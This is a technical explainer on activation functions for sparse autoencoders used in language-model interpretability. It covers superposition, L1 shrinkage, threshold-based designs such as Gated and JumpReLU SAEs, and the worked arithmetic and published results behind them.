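# Activation functions for sparse autoencoders: shrinkage, dead latents and how the designs are compared

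## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does its activation function do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that copies the internal activity of a larger one while using only a few of its many hidden units, or latents, for any one input. Each latent has a fixed direction, and the copy is a sum of a few of these directions from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each latent will match something a person can name, such as legal language or Hebrew text. The SAE's activation function turns the encoder's raw scores into the final latent values. Many of the designs published since 2023 differ mainly in this function and the training loss that goes with it.

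### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The text passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model has a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which has 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M, a small open model. An SAE takes one token's activation vector at a time, always from the same place in the model.

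Interpreting the vector one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions an image model in which one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates to be interpretable in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture favours the coordinate axes over any other direction.

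The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the model represents. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is present, the layer's activation vector also points slightly along the directions of overlapping features, and they look faintly present too. If features are rare, few of them occur together and interference stays low.

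In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent four times in five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

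Whether large language models do the same is less settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, still classes superposition as a hypothesis and points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show why with an example of one neuron that is either on or off and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

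SAEs do not strictly depend on the hypothesis. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) remark in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if it missed some of the model's computation. That seems right, but the case for a given SAE then rests on showing that its decomposition has all three properties.

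### The equations

Let **x** be an activation vector with n numbers, and let the SAE have M latents, with M much larger than n. The encoder computes a score for each latent, the pre-activation, and passes the scores through the activation function σ:

$$\pi = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad f = \sigma(\pi)$$

The decoder then builds the copy:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,d_i$$

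Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix W_enc and an entry in the encoder bias b_enc. The product of that row with x, plus the bias entry, is the pre-activation π_i, which measures how far the input points in the latent's encoder direction. The latent's value f_i is zero or positive. Its decoder direction d_i is a column of W_dec, and the decoder bias b_dec is a constant offset added to every reconstruction. Some versions subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which changes little because b_enc can absorb the shift. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between a unit of the SAE and the thing in the model that the unit may or may not capture.

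The first SAEs for language models used the rectified linear unit, ReLU(π) = max(0, π), as σ. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. Papers often divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) does. On that scale, 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. The second term is a penalty for using many latents, and the coefficient λ sets how strongly training favors sparsity over accuracy.

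The natural choice for S is the number of non-zero latents. Averaged over inputs, this count is called L0 and is the standard measure of sparsity. An L0 of 50 means that an average of 50 latents are non-zero per token. But ordinary gradient training can't minimize this count directly, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Moving a latent from 2.0 to 1.9, for example, leaves the count unchanged. The early SAEs therefore used the L1 norm, which for non-negative latents is the sum of their values. Its gradient is non-zero for every latent above zero, and it pushes small values to exactly zero.

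The L1 penalty can be reduced without switching off any latents. Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this would push the penalty towards zero. The common fix is to hold every decoder direction at length one.

The activation function σ determines which latents are on and sets the value of each one that is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues built their Gated design on this distinction between detecting a feature and estimating its magnitude. With ReLU, a latent is on when its pre-activation exceeds zero, and its value is the distance above zero, so any change to the cut-off also changes the value.

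### An example with four latents

A small example with two input dimensions and four latents shows the difference. Each encoder row equals its latent's decoder direction, the decoder bias is zero, and the input is x = (3, 0).

| Latent | Direction | Encoder bias | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | −1.0 | −1.0 |

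Latent 2 scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 − 1.4 = 0.4. The input lies exactly along the direction of latent 1, so latents 2 and 3 score above zero only because their directions overlap with latent 1's. This is the interference expected under superposition.

| Activation function | Latent values | Copy | Squared error | Latents on | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | (3.36, 0.16) | 0.16 | 3 | 3.6 |
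| ReLU, every encoder bias lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | (2.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Keep the largest one | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |

Plain ReLU lets both false positives through. Lowering the biases removes them, but it also reduces the correct latent by 0.5, which makes the reconstruction worse. A threshold discards the low scores and leaves the correct latent at 3.0. Keeping only the largest score has the same effect here. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison to motivate JumpReLU, which outputs π when π exceeds a threshold θ and zero otherwise. TopK keeps the k largest scores instead of only one.

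The two rules give different results on some other inputs. For x = (3, 1), the pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, −0.6 and 0. The threshold keeps latents 1 and 2, which gives a copy of (3.72, 0.96) and a squared error of 0.52. Keeping only the largest gives (3, 0) again, with a squared error of 1. Neither copy is exact, although 2.25 times the first direction plus 1.25 times the second would reproduce x exactly. The encoder gives latent 1 a score of 3.0 instead of 2.25 because the second direction overlaps with the first, and neither rule corrects this. Some of an SAE's error therefore comes from the encoder's scores, whatever activation function follows them.

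The example is also an easy case for a threshold, because the true score is far from the spurious ones. When true and spurious scores overlap, any cut-off will let through some false positives or drop some weak but genuine activations.

### Where the functions came from

The idea of a sparse dictionary is older than its use on neural networks. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that any natural image consists of a few descriptors from a large set. Their cost function, like modern ones, added a sparseness term to the squared error, and L1 (the absolute value) was one of the three forms they tried for that term. They trained 192 basis functions on small patches of nature photographs, and these became localised, oriented, edge-like patterns, much like the response patterns of simple cells in the mammalian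 visual cortex. Their method had to solve a new optimisation problem for every image to find the coefficients. An SAE replaces that search with a single pass through its encoder, which takes far less computation but is less exact.

The activation functions of 2024 also have precursors in image research from a decade earlier. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the k largest hidden units, set the rest to zero, and used no sparsity penalty or other nonlinearity. They tested the design on handwritten digits and photographs of toys. On the digits, changing k also changed what the units represented. The units learned very local strokes with k = 100 and longer, more global ones with k = 40.

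Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, came close to the later diagnosis of ReLU. They found that the usual ways of regularising an autoencoder drive the hidden biases to large negative values, and they blamed this on the hidden units having to both select the weight vectors and supply their coefficients. The second row of the results table above shows the same conflict. Their replacement activation function passes a unit's input through unchanged when it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise, which is the JumpReLU formula with one threshold for all units. They set that threshold by hand, at 1.0 in most experiments, and removed it after training. In both of these papers, the main test of an autoencoder was how well a classifier performed on its codes, which is a different goal from finding units that a person can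 interpret.

Research on superposition gave the method a new purpose. After *Toy Models of Superposition*, researchers at Conjecture built artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on them. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reports that the decoder recovered the true directions as long as λ stayed within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. This was encouraging but limited evidence, because the data had been built from sparse directions. The results on a small language model looked different enough that the researchers called for further experiments.

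Two papers in the autumn of 2023 gave evidence from real language models that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU autoencoders on Pythia models. They scored each latent by having a language model write a description of it and then predict its values from that description. On average, the latents scored higher than single coordinates, random directions and the directions from principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the final layer.

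Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They studied one dictionary, with 4,096 latents, in detail. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that a blinded human evaluator rated the latents far more interpretable than the neurons. The team had also tried stronger dictionary-learning algorithms but chose SAEs, partly because they scale to more data. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

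Both papers used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which became the baseline for later designs. Those designs address three training failures: shrinkage, where active latents have values that are too small; dead latents, which never or almost never fire; and dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens.

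## Why does the L1 penalty make active latents too small?

Under an L1 penalty, every unit of latent value adds to the training loss, even when the latent should be active. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by making correctly active latents slightly too small, although this makes its reconstruction slightly worse. This is shrinkage, which some researchers call feature suppression. It already occurs in an SAE with a single latent, where the arithmetic is simple.

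### Shrinkage in one latent

Let the decoder direction have length one, and let the input lie along it with strength a, so that the latent's value f ought to equal a. Training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to f, −2(a − f) + λ, is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, the best value of f is zero. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the best value is 0.5, where the loss is 0.75 (0.25 for the error and 0.5 for the penalty). The loss is 1 both at f = 1, which copies a exactly, and at f = 0, where the latent is inactive.

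The amount lost, λ/2, is the same for strong and weak features. It also doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) found that for a feature present with probability p, p cancels out. Their loss function divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d, so the amount lost becomes cd/2, where c is their penalty coefficient. With their values for Pythia-70M (c = 0.002, d = 512), this is about 0.51, and an SAE would drop any isolated feature weaker than that.

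Unlike the L1 penalty, an exact L0 cost adds the same λ to the loss whatever value an active latent takes. An active latent therefore has its lowest loss, λ, when its value is a, while an inactive latent has a loss of a². So the best choice is to set the latent to a if a² exceeds λ and to zero otherwise.

| True strength a | Value under L1, λ = 1 | Share of a lost under L1 | Value under L0, λ = 1 | Value under L0, λ = 0.25 |
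|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 63% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 42% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 25% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5.0 | 4.5 | 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the last column, the L0 cut-off is 0.5, the same as the L1 cut-off in the second column. The two penalties then select the same latents and differ only in the values they produce. The L1 rule, known in signal processing as soft thresholding, subtracts a constant from every value above the cut-off, while the L0 rule, known as hard thresholding, leaves those values unchanged.

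*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) showed that the common activation functions exactly solve the problem of finding the non-negative vector that minimises the squared distance to the encoder's scores plus a sparsity cost. An L1 cost gives a ReLU applied after subtracting a constant from each score, an L0 cost gives JumpReLU, and a hard limit of k non-zero entries gives TopK. (The paper's error term has a factor of one half, so its cut-offs for L1 and L0 are λ and √(2λ) rather than the λ/2 and √λ above.) An ordinary ReLU SAE can subtract the constant by lowering its encoder biases.

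### Why the encoder bias cannot undo it

Shrinkage is hard to remove from a ReLU SAE because, as in the four-latent example, the same bias also controls false positives. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this in their Gated SAE paper with a feature that is present half the time. When it is present, the encoder's score is around 2, with standard deviation 0.5. When it is absent, interference from other features gives scores around 0, with standard deviation 1. A ReLU latent outputs m(s − t) when the score s exceeds t, where the bias sets t and the length of the encoder row sets m.

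With t = 0 and m = 1, the values are right when the feature is present, but the latent also fires on half of the inputs that lack it. Raising t to 1 cuts these false positives to about 16% but lowers the average value of a true activation from 2 to 1. Setting m = 2 brings the average back to 2 but doubles the spread, so a score of 1.5 comes out as 1 and a score of 2.5 comes out as 3. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 avoids both the lower average and the wider spread. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer the example to build intuition and did not test it on a real model.

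The L1 penalty also does little to suppress small false positives. A latent that wrongly fires at 0.05 adds 0.05λ to the loss, whereas an L0 penalty would add the full λ. ReLU SAEs therefore keep many faint activations, which raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a low L1 penalty and then setting its small activations to zero was sometimes a better way to reach a given sparsity than training with a higher penalty.

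### Cheating with a longer decoder

The loophole of using smaller latent values and longer decoder directions also reduces shrinkage. Suppose the single latent has a decoder direction of length s, so that it contributes g = sf to the copy. The loss is then (a − g)² + (λ/s)g, so making the direction ten times longer has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. With a = 1 and λ = 1, increasing s from 1 to 10 raises the contribution that minimizes the loss from 0.5 to 0.95.

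Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 reduces shrinkage, but it also lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.05, so the latent now switches on for weak interference. Under an L1 penalty, the cut-off and the amount subtracted both equal λ/2, so changing the strength of the penalty can't lower one without lowering the other.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a collection of short research notes, the company's interpretability team replaced the usual fix, unit-length decoder directions, with a norm-weighted penalty:

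$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

Decoder directions can now have any length, and lengthening one doesn't lower the penalty, because the penalty depends on f_i‖d_i‖, the size of the latent's contribution. After training, the team multiplies each encoder row and bias by the length of the matching decoder direction and divides the direction by that length. The resulting SAE has unit directions and identical outputs, and each latent's value is f_i‖d_i‖. The team believed this was its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*, although it had not tested all its changes separately.

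With one latent, the norm-weighted loss is (a − g)² + λg for any decoder length, so shrinkage is the same as with unit-length directions. The team's default was λ = 5, with activations rescaled to an average length of √n, which is about 22.6 for activations with n = 512 numbers. At that setting, an isolated latent would lose 2.5. The update lists shrinkage among the things still to improve.

### How large is shrinkage in practice?

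Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias, here written R:

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

Dividing every reconstruction by R gives the lowest squared error that a single rescaling can achieve. An unbiased SAE has R = 1, and an SAE with shrinkage has R below 1. (The paper's symbol for R is γ, which also stands for outlier severity.) In the one-latent example, R is f/a, or one half.

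A similar condition holds with many latents. At the minimum of the L1 loss, the derivative for each active latent is zero, which gives d_i · (x − x̂) = λ/2. The error x − x̂ therefore has a positive component along every active decoder direction. If the decoder bias is zero, then for a single input R = ‖x̂‖² / (‖x̂‖² + (λ/2)Σf_i), which is below 1 for any positive λ.

The paper's results for Gemma-7B, an open Google model, are consistent with this. They come from ReLU SAEs trained on the attention output of layer 20. The λ values are tiny because the training code divides the squared error by the number of dimensions and by the average activation length.

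| λ | L0 | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 330 | 0.895 |
| 0.00002 | 97 | 0.878 |
| 0.00003 | 50 | 0.841 |
| 0.00005 | 25 | 0.786 |
| 0.00007 | 16 | 0.755 |
| 0.00009 | 11 | 0.715 |

Gated SAEs at the same site, which apply the penalty only to feature detection, had R between 0.99 and 1.04. Shrinkage also varies by site. In Pythia-2.8B, R was between 0.75 and 0.82 for the attention output of layer 28 but between 0.97 and 0.98 for the residual stream at layer 4. The decoder bias may account for some of this difference, because it adds to the length of the copy and is not penalized.

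R can also hide severe shrinkage in weak latents, because strong ones dominate it. If two perpendicular features have strengths 5 and 1 and each loses 0.5, the weaker latent is at half its proper value while R is still 0.89. R can also be unreliable when training goes wrong. Several of the Gemma-7B SAEs had R well above 1, and in most of these only a small share of the latents were alive. One in the residual stream of layer 20 had an R of 2.18 with under 10% of its latents alive.

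Wright and Sharkey used a simpler measure, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input. For the residual stream of Pythia-70M, the average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in five of the six layers and 0.995 in the last. This ratio overstates shrinkage because a reconstruction that misses a feature is also shorter than its input. For example, if the input is (4, 3) and the reconstruction is (4, 0), the ratio is 0.8, even though the captured part has the right size and R is 1.

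### Repairs that keep the ReLU

The most direct fix is to use the penalty to select the active latents, then correct their values without it. After fitting a Lasso, which is a regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients, statisticians similarly refit the selected variables with no penalty. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent of a trained SAE a scaling factor, then resumed training without the penalty and with parts of the SAE frozen.

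The encoder had to stay frozen because retraining any part of it, even the biases alone, made the SAE drastically less sparse. With the penalty gone, nothing in the loss limited how many latents the encoder activated. The variants that did not retrain it kept L0 unchanged. Learning only the scaling factors lowered the squared error by 6.0%, averaged over layers, and closed 15.6% of the perplexity gap (how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations). Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 8.8% and 24.1%. A control that continued the original training gained only 0.2% and 0.5%, so the improvement did not come from the extra data.

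These gains are modest, and most of the reconstruction error remained. The fine-tuning also let Wright and Sharkey test the one-latent formula. As the formula predicts, weaker latents needed larger multiplicative corrections (a correlation of −0.71 on a log scale), and the additive correction had almost no relation to strength (−0.08). The formula predicts no effect of firing frequency, but latents that fired more often needed more correction, with a correlation of 0.79 for the scaling factor. Interactions between latents, which the formula leaves out, are a plausible cause.

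Another approach changes the shape of the penalty. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), Jermyn and colleagues replaced the L1 term with (A/B) tanh(Bf), where A and B are constants. The slope of this function is A at zero, the same as an L1 penalty with coefficient A, and falls towards zero as f grows. The penalty therefore pushes barely active latents towards zero about as hard as L1 does, but has almost no effect on strongly active ones. With A = B = 1, a latent of true strength 3 settles at about 2.995, compared with 2.5 under L1. A latent of true strength 1 settles at about 0.67 instead of 0.5, so weak latents still shrink.

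The tanh SAEs recovered more of the language model's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues traced the problem to many dense latents, which fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. They varied both constants over a wide range and tried small changes to the architecture, but neither fixed the problem. They considered whether L1 works because it penalises strong activations. The simplest version of this theory implies that a strong enough tanh penalty would remove the dense latents, but it did not.

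The team dropped the tanh penalty, but Anthropic judged it less harshly after comparing Gated and TopK SAEs with standard ones. That comparison also found dense latents, which were a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage and seemed harmful mainly when L0 was high. On this later view, the tanh penalty may have been less of a failure than it first seemed, at least for large dictionaries at low L0.

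### Does correcting the values fix the SAE?

In the same comparison, Anthropic raised the concern that any fix of this kind might correct shrinkage and substantially reduce reconstruction error without changing the set of feature directions the autoencoder learns.

To separate the two effects, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the MLP activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and froze all the weights. They then learned a new scale and shift for each latent, which they applied to the pre-activations when computing the values of active latents. The frozen encoder still determined which latents were active. This "rescale and shift" version has the same architecture as a Gated SAE and keeps the old encoder and decoder directions, so any improvement must come from better values.

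It removed the shrinkage, but at a given L0 it recovered only a small part of the advantage that Gated SAEs of the same dictionary size had over the original ReLU SAEs. Most of that advantage must therefore come from better encoder directions, decoder directions or both. The evidence comes from one site in one very small model. The size of the advantage also depends on which dictionary sizes are compared. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that Gated SAEs outperform ReLU SAEs of equal width by more than they outperform ReLU SAEs with 50% more latents, which are the fairer match for training compute.

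The derivative condition above suggests how an L1 penalty could distort decoder directions. Training moves each active latent's direction towards the reconstruction error. Because of shrinkage, this error contains a little of every active direction, so each direction drifts towards those of the latents that fire with it. For example, take two perpendicular features, both of strength 1, and tilt the first latent's direction towards the second by 0.1 radians. Reconstructing both features exactly now requires latent values of 1.005 and 0.900, so their sum falls from 2 to about 1.905. With λ = 1, the tilt lowers the L1 penalty by 0.095 whenever both features occur, and adds a squared error of only 0.01 when the first occurs alone. An L0 penalty would stay the same when both occur, since both latents are still on. This mechanism is only a sketch, and the experiment on GELU-1L did not test it directly.

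In a second comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the decoders alone, discarding the encoders and using a search algorithm to pick the latents and their values for each input. Gated decoders did slightly better at most sparsity levels. The best ReLU decoder nearly matched the best Gated one, but it came from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 99, compared with about 20 for the Gated SAE. So ReLU SAEs can learn good directions when the penalty is weak, but the directions seem to get worse as the penalty grows. The L0 of 99 probably exaggerates the difference in sparsity, because it includes all the faint activations that ReLU SAEs keep.

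Value correction appears much more effective on artificial data. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, compressed 32 known features into 8 dimensions and trained L1 and TopK SAEs on the result. Re-optimising only the values of the latents that were already active closed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap and raised the values by 22.5%. The same procedure changed the TopK values by −0.05%. However, the SAEs also learned different directions. At an L0 of about 4, the TopK dictionary contained a close match for all 22 features that the small model represented well, while the L1 dictionary contained one for 77% of them. Both dictionaries matched the features poorly at higher L0.

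An L1 penalty does not always harm the directions that latents learn. In TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on size, several latents that each point partly along the activations' main axis of variation can reproduce it as well as one latent that points straight along it. An L1 penalty favours the aligned latent, because partly aligned latents need larger values to reproduce the same variation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the effect of adding this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At the strongest setting, the share of partly aligned latents among the 50 most important fell from 93.6% to 73%. The rest of each decoder direction also became more similar between SAEs trained from different random starting points.

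## How do Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders separate detection from magnitude?

The repairs described so far are applied after an L1 penalty has already shaped the SAE's directions. From the start of training, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs separate detection from magnitude. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so each design needs a substitute signal to train the cut-off. The two designs differ more in this signal than in the function they compute.

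### The Gated encoder

The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in April 2024, computes two scores for each latent:

$$\pi_{gate} = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}, \qquad \pi_{mag} = W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}$$

$$f = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{gate} > 0]\odot \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{mag})$$

The indicator is 1 for each latent with a positive gate score and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists latent by latent. A latent with a gate score of 0.01 has the same value as one with a gate score of 10 if their magnitude scores are equal.

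A second encoder matrix would add 50% to the SAE's parameters. Gated SAEs avoid this by using the same encoder directions for both paths. Row i of W_mag is row i of W_gate multiplied by exp(r_i), where r_i is a learned number. This adds only a bias and a rescaling factor for each latent, so a Gated SAE with M latents has 2M more parameters than a ReLU SAE of the same size.

With tied weights, the two paths reduce to a single encoder followed by a JumpReLU. Let s be the input's projection on a latent's gate row, and let ρ = exp(r). The gate opens when s exceeds −b_gate. The magnitude score z = ρs + b_mag rises with s, so the gate opens exactly when z exceeds

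$$\theta = b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate}$$

For example, ρ = 2, b_gate = −1 and b_mag = 0.5 give a threshold of 2.5. A projection of 0.9 gives a magnitude score of 2.3 but leaves the gate closed, so the latent is zero. A projection of 1.2 gives a score of 2.9 and opens the gate, so the latent is 2.9.

The jump disappears if b_mag equals ρb_gate, because θ is then zero and the function is a plain ReLU. When a reader on the AI Alignment Forum asked whether the SAE needs b_mag, Rajamanoharan and colleagues predicted that tying the two biases in this way would do no better than applying "rescale and shift" to a trained ReLU SAE.

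A jump also causes problems for methods that estimate a latent's effect by adding up derivatives along a path between two inputs. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and its score falls from 2 to 0. Its value drops by 2, but its derivative is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the method counts a drop of only 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also considered whether a step function might let an SAE fit patterns that the language model, which has no steps, could not use. They found no sign of this in tests on held-out data or in human ratings, but neither checked whether the latents play a causal role in the model.

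### Training the gate

If the loss were the squared error plus λ times the number of open gates, the gate bias would get no training signal, because the gates are step functions and their gradient is zero, as it is for L0. The shared directions would get a signal only through the magnitude path.

Penalising the positive part of the gate score restores a gradient, but this gradient only pushes gates shut. If nothing opposes it, the lowest loss comes from gates that never open. The full loss therefore has three terms:

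$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate,i}) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}))\rVert^2$$

The reconstruction term trains the magnitude path and the decoder. The final, auxiliary term measures how well the positive gate scores would rebuild x if they were latent values. The sparsity and auxiliary terms together form the loss of an ordinary ReLU SAE. A Gated SAE thus contains a ReLU SAE but uses only its list of active latents.

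In the one-latent example with λ = 1 and a = 1, the inner ReLU SAE has a gate score of 0.5, while the magnitude path, which has no penalty, outputs 1. The Gated SAE keeps the L1 cut-off of λ/2 but doesn't subtract λ/2 from active latents.

The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient does not reach the decoder's weights. Otherwise, the shrunken gate scores would help shape the directions used in the real reconstruction, and the L1 penalty would distort them again. The extra decoder pass raises the compute for a training step by 50%. Total training time usually grows much less, because much of it goes to generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

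Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the auxiliary term optimises for good reconstruction from the gate scores, which nobody especially wants. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that L1-penalised reconstruction was already known to teach an encoder reasonably well which features are present, and that better auxiliary tasks might exist. In making this empirical defence, they concede that the Gated SAE still uses the L1 method to select latents, though no longer to set their values.

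### Which parts of the Gated design matter?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and retrained SAEs on the MLP activations of GELU-1L, the one-layer model they also used for the "rescale and shift" test.

| Change | Effect on the sparsity-fidelity curve |
|---|---|
| Let the auxiliary term train the decoder | Worse |
| Give the two paths separate encoder directions | Slightly worse |
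| Remove the rescaling factor r | Slightly worse |

The result for separate directions is the most surprising, because an untied encoder can represent everything a tied one can. Sharing directions saves parameters without reducing quality, at least at this site. The paper concludes that every key part of the method was necessary for strong performance, but this overstates the importance of the tying and the rescaling factor, which made only small differences.

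Freezing the decoder may also matter less in other set-ups. For their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a variant of the Gated SAE on Gemma 2 9B that used the norm-weighted L1 penalty and let the auxiliary term train the decoder. It had a similar sparsity-fidelity curve to the original but did not need resampling, the periodic re-initialisation of dead latents.

Part of the Gated SAE's advantage over a ReLU SAE may also come from the threshold alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning a ReLU SAE's many weak activations after training, which takes little compute, might close some of the gap. At many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as unpruned ReLU SAEs for the same fidelity.

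### JumpReLU and the missing gradient

In *Jumping Ahead*, published in July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed the inner ReLU SAE and trained the thresholds directly. A JumpReLU SAE has one encoder and a learned positive threshold θ_i for each latent:

$$f_i = \pi_i\, H(\pi_i - \theta_i), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$$

H is the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The sum is the number of active latents, so the penalty doesn't cause shrinkage, and lengthening the decoder directions doesn't lower it. The team still fixed the decoder directions at length one, and later found that dropping this constraint didn't change the sparsity-fidelity curve.

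The threshold appears only inside step functions. For an input with a score of 0.8, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. The derivative of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero for every input except one whose score exactly equals the threshold, where the loss jumps.

The encoder and decoder receive gradients only from the reconstruction error, through the latents that are on. The L0 term trains only the thresholds, so they alone control sparsity.

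### Where a threshold settles

Training gets around the missing gradient by using the average loss over all inputs, which changes smoothly with the threshold. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off for the few inputs whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. If the density of scores there is 0.02 and the threshold rises by 0.01, the latent switches off for 2 inputs in 10,000.

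For each of these inputs, the loss changes in two ways. It falls by λ, because one fewer latent is on. It also rises by whatever the latent had contributed to the reconstruction. If r is the error without the latent and d its decoder direction, then switching it on at value θ changes the squared error from ‖r‖² to ‖r − θd‖², a reduction of 2θ d·r − θ². The paper writes this reduction as

$$I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x - \hat{x})$$

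with the convention that a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half on. The gradient of the average loss is then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i(x)\mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

where p_i is the probability density of the latent's scores. If barely active latents reduce the error by more than λ on average, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold to let more of them through. If they reduce it by less than λ, training raises the threshold. It settles where a barely active latent's expected help in reconstruction equals λ. The density affects only the speed, because a threshold with few scores nearby has little effect on the loss.

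With one latent and no interference, this help is θ², so the threshold settles at √λ, the hard-thresholding cut-off from the previous section.

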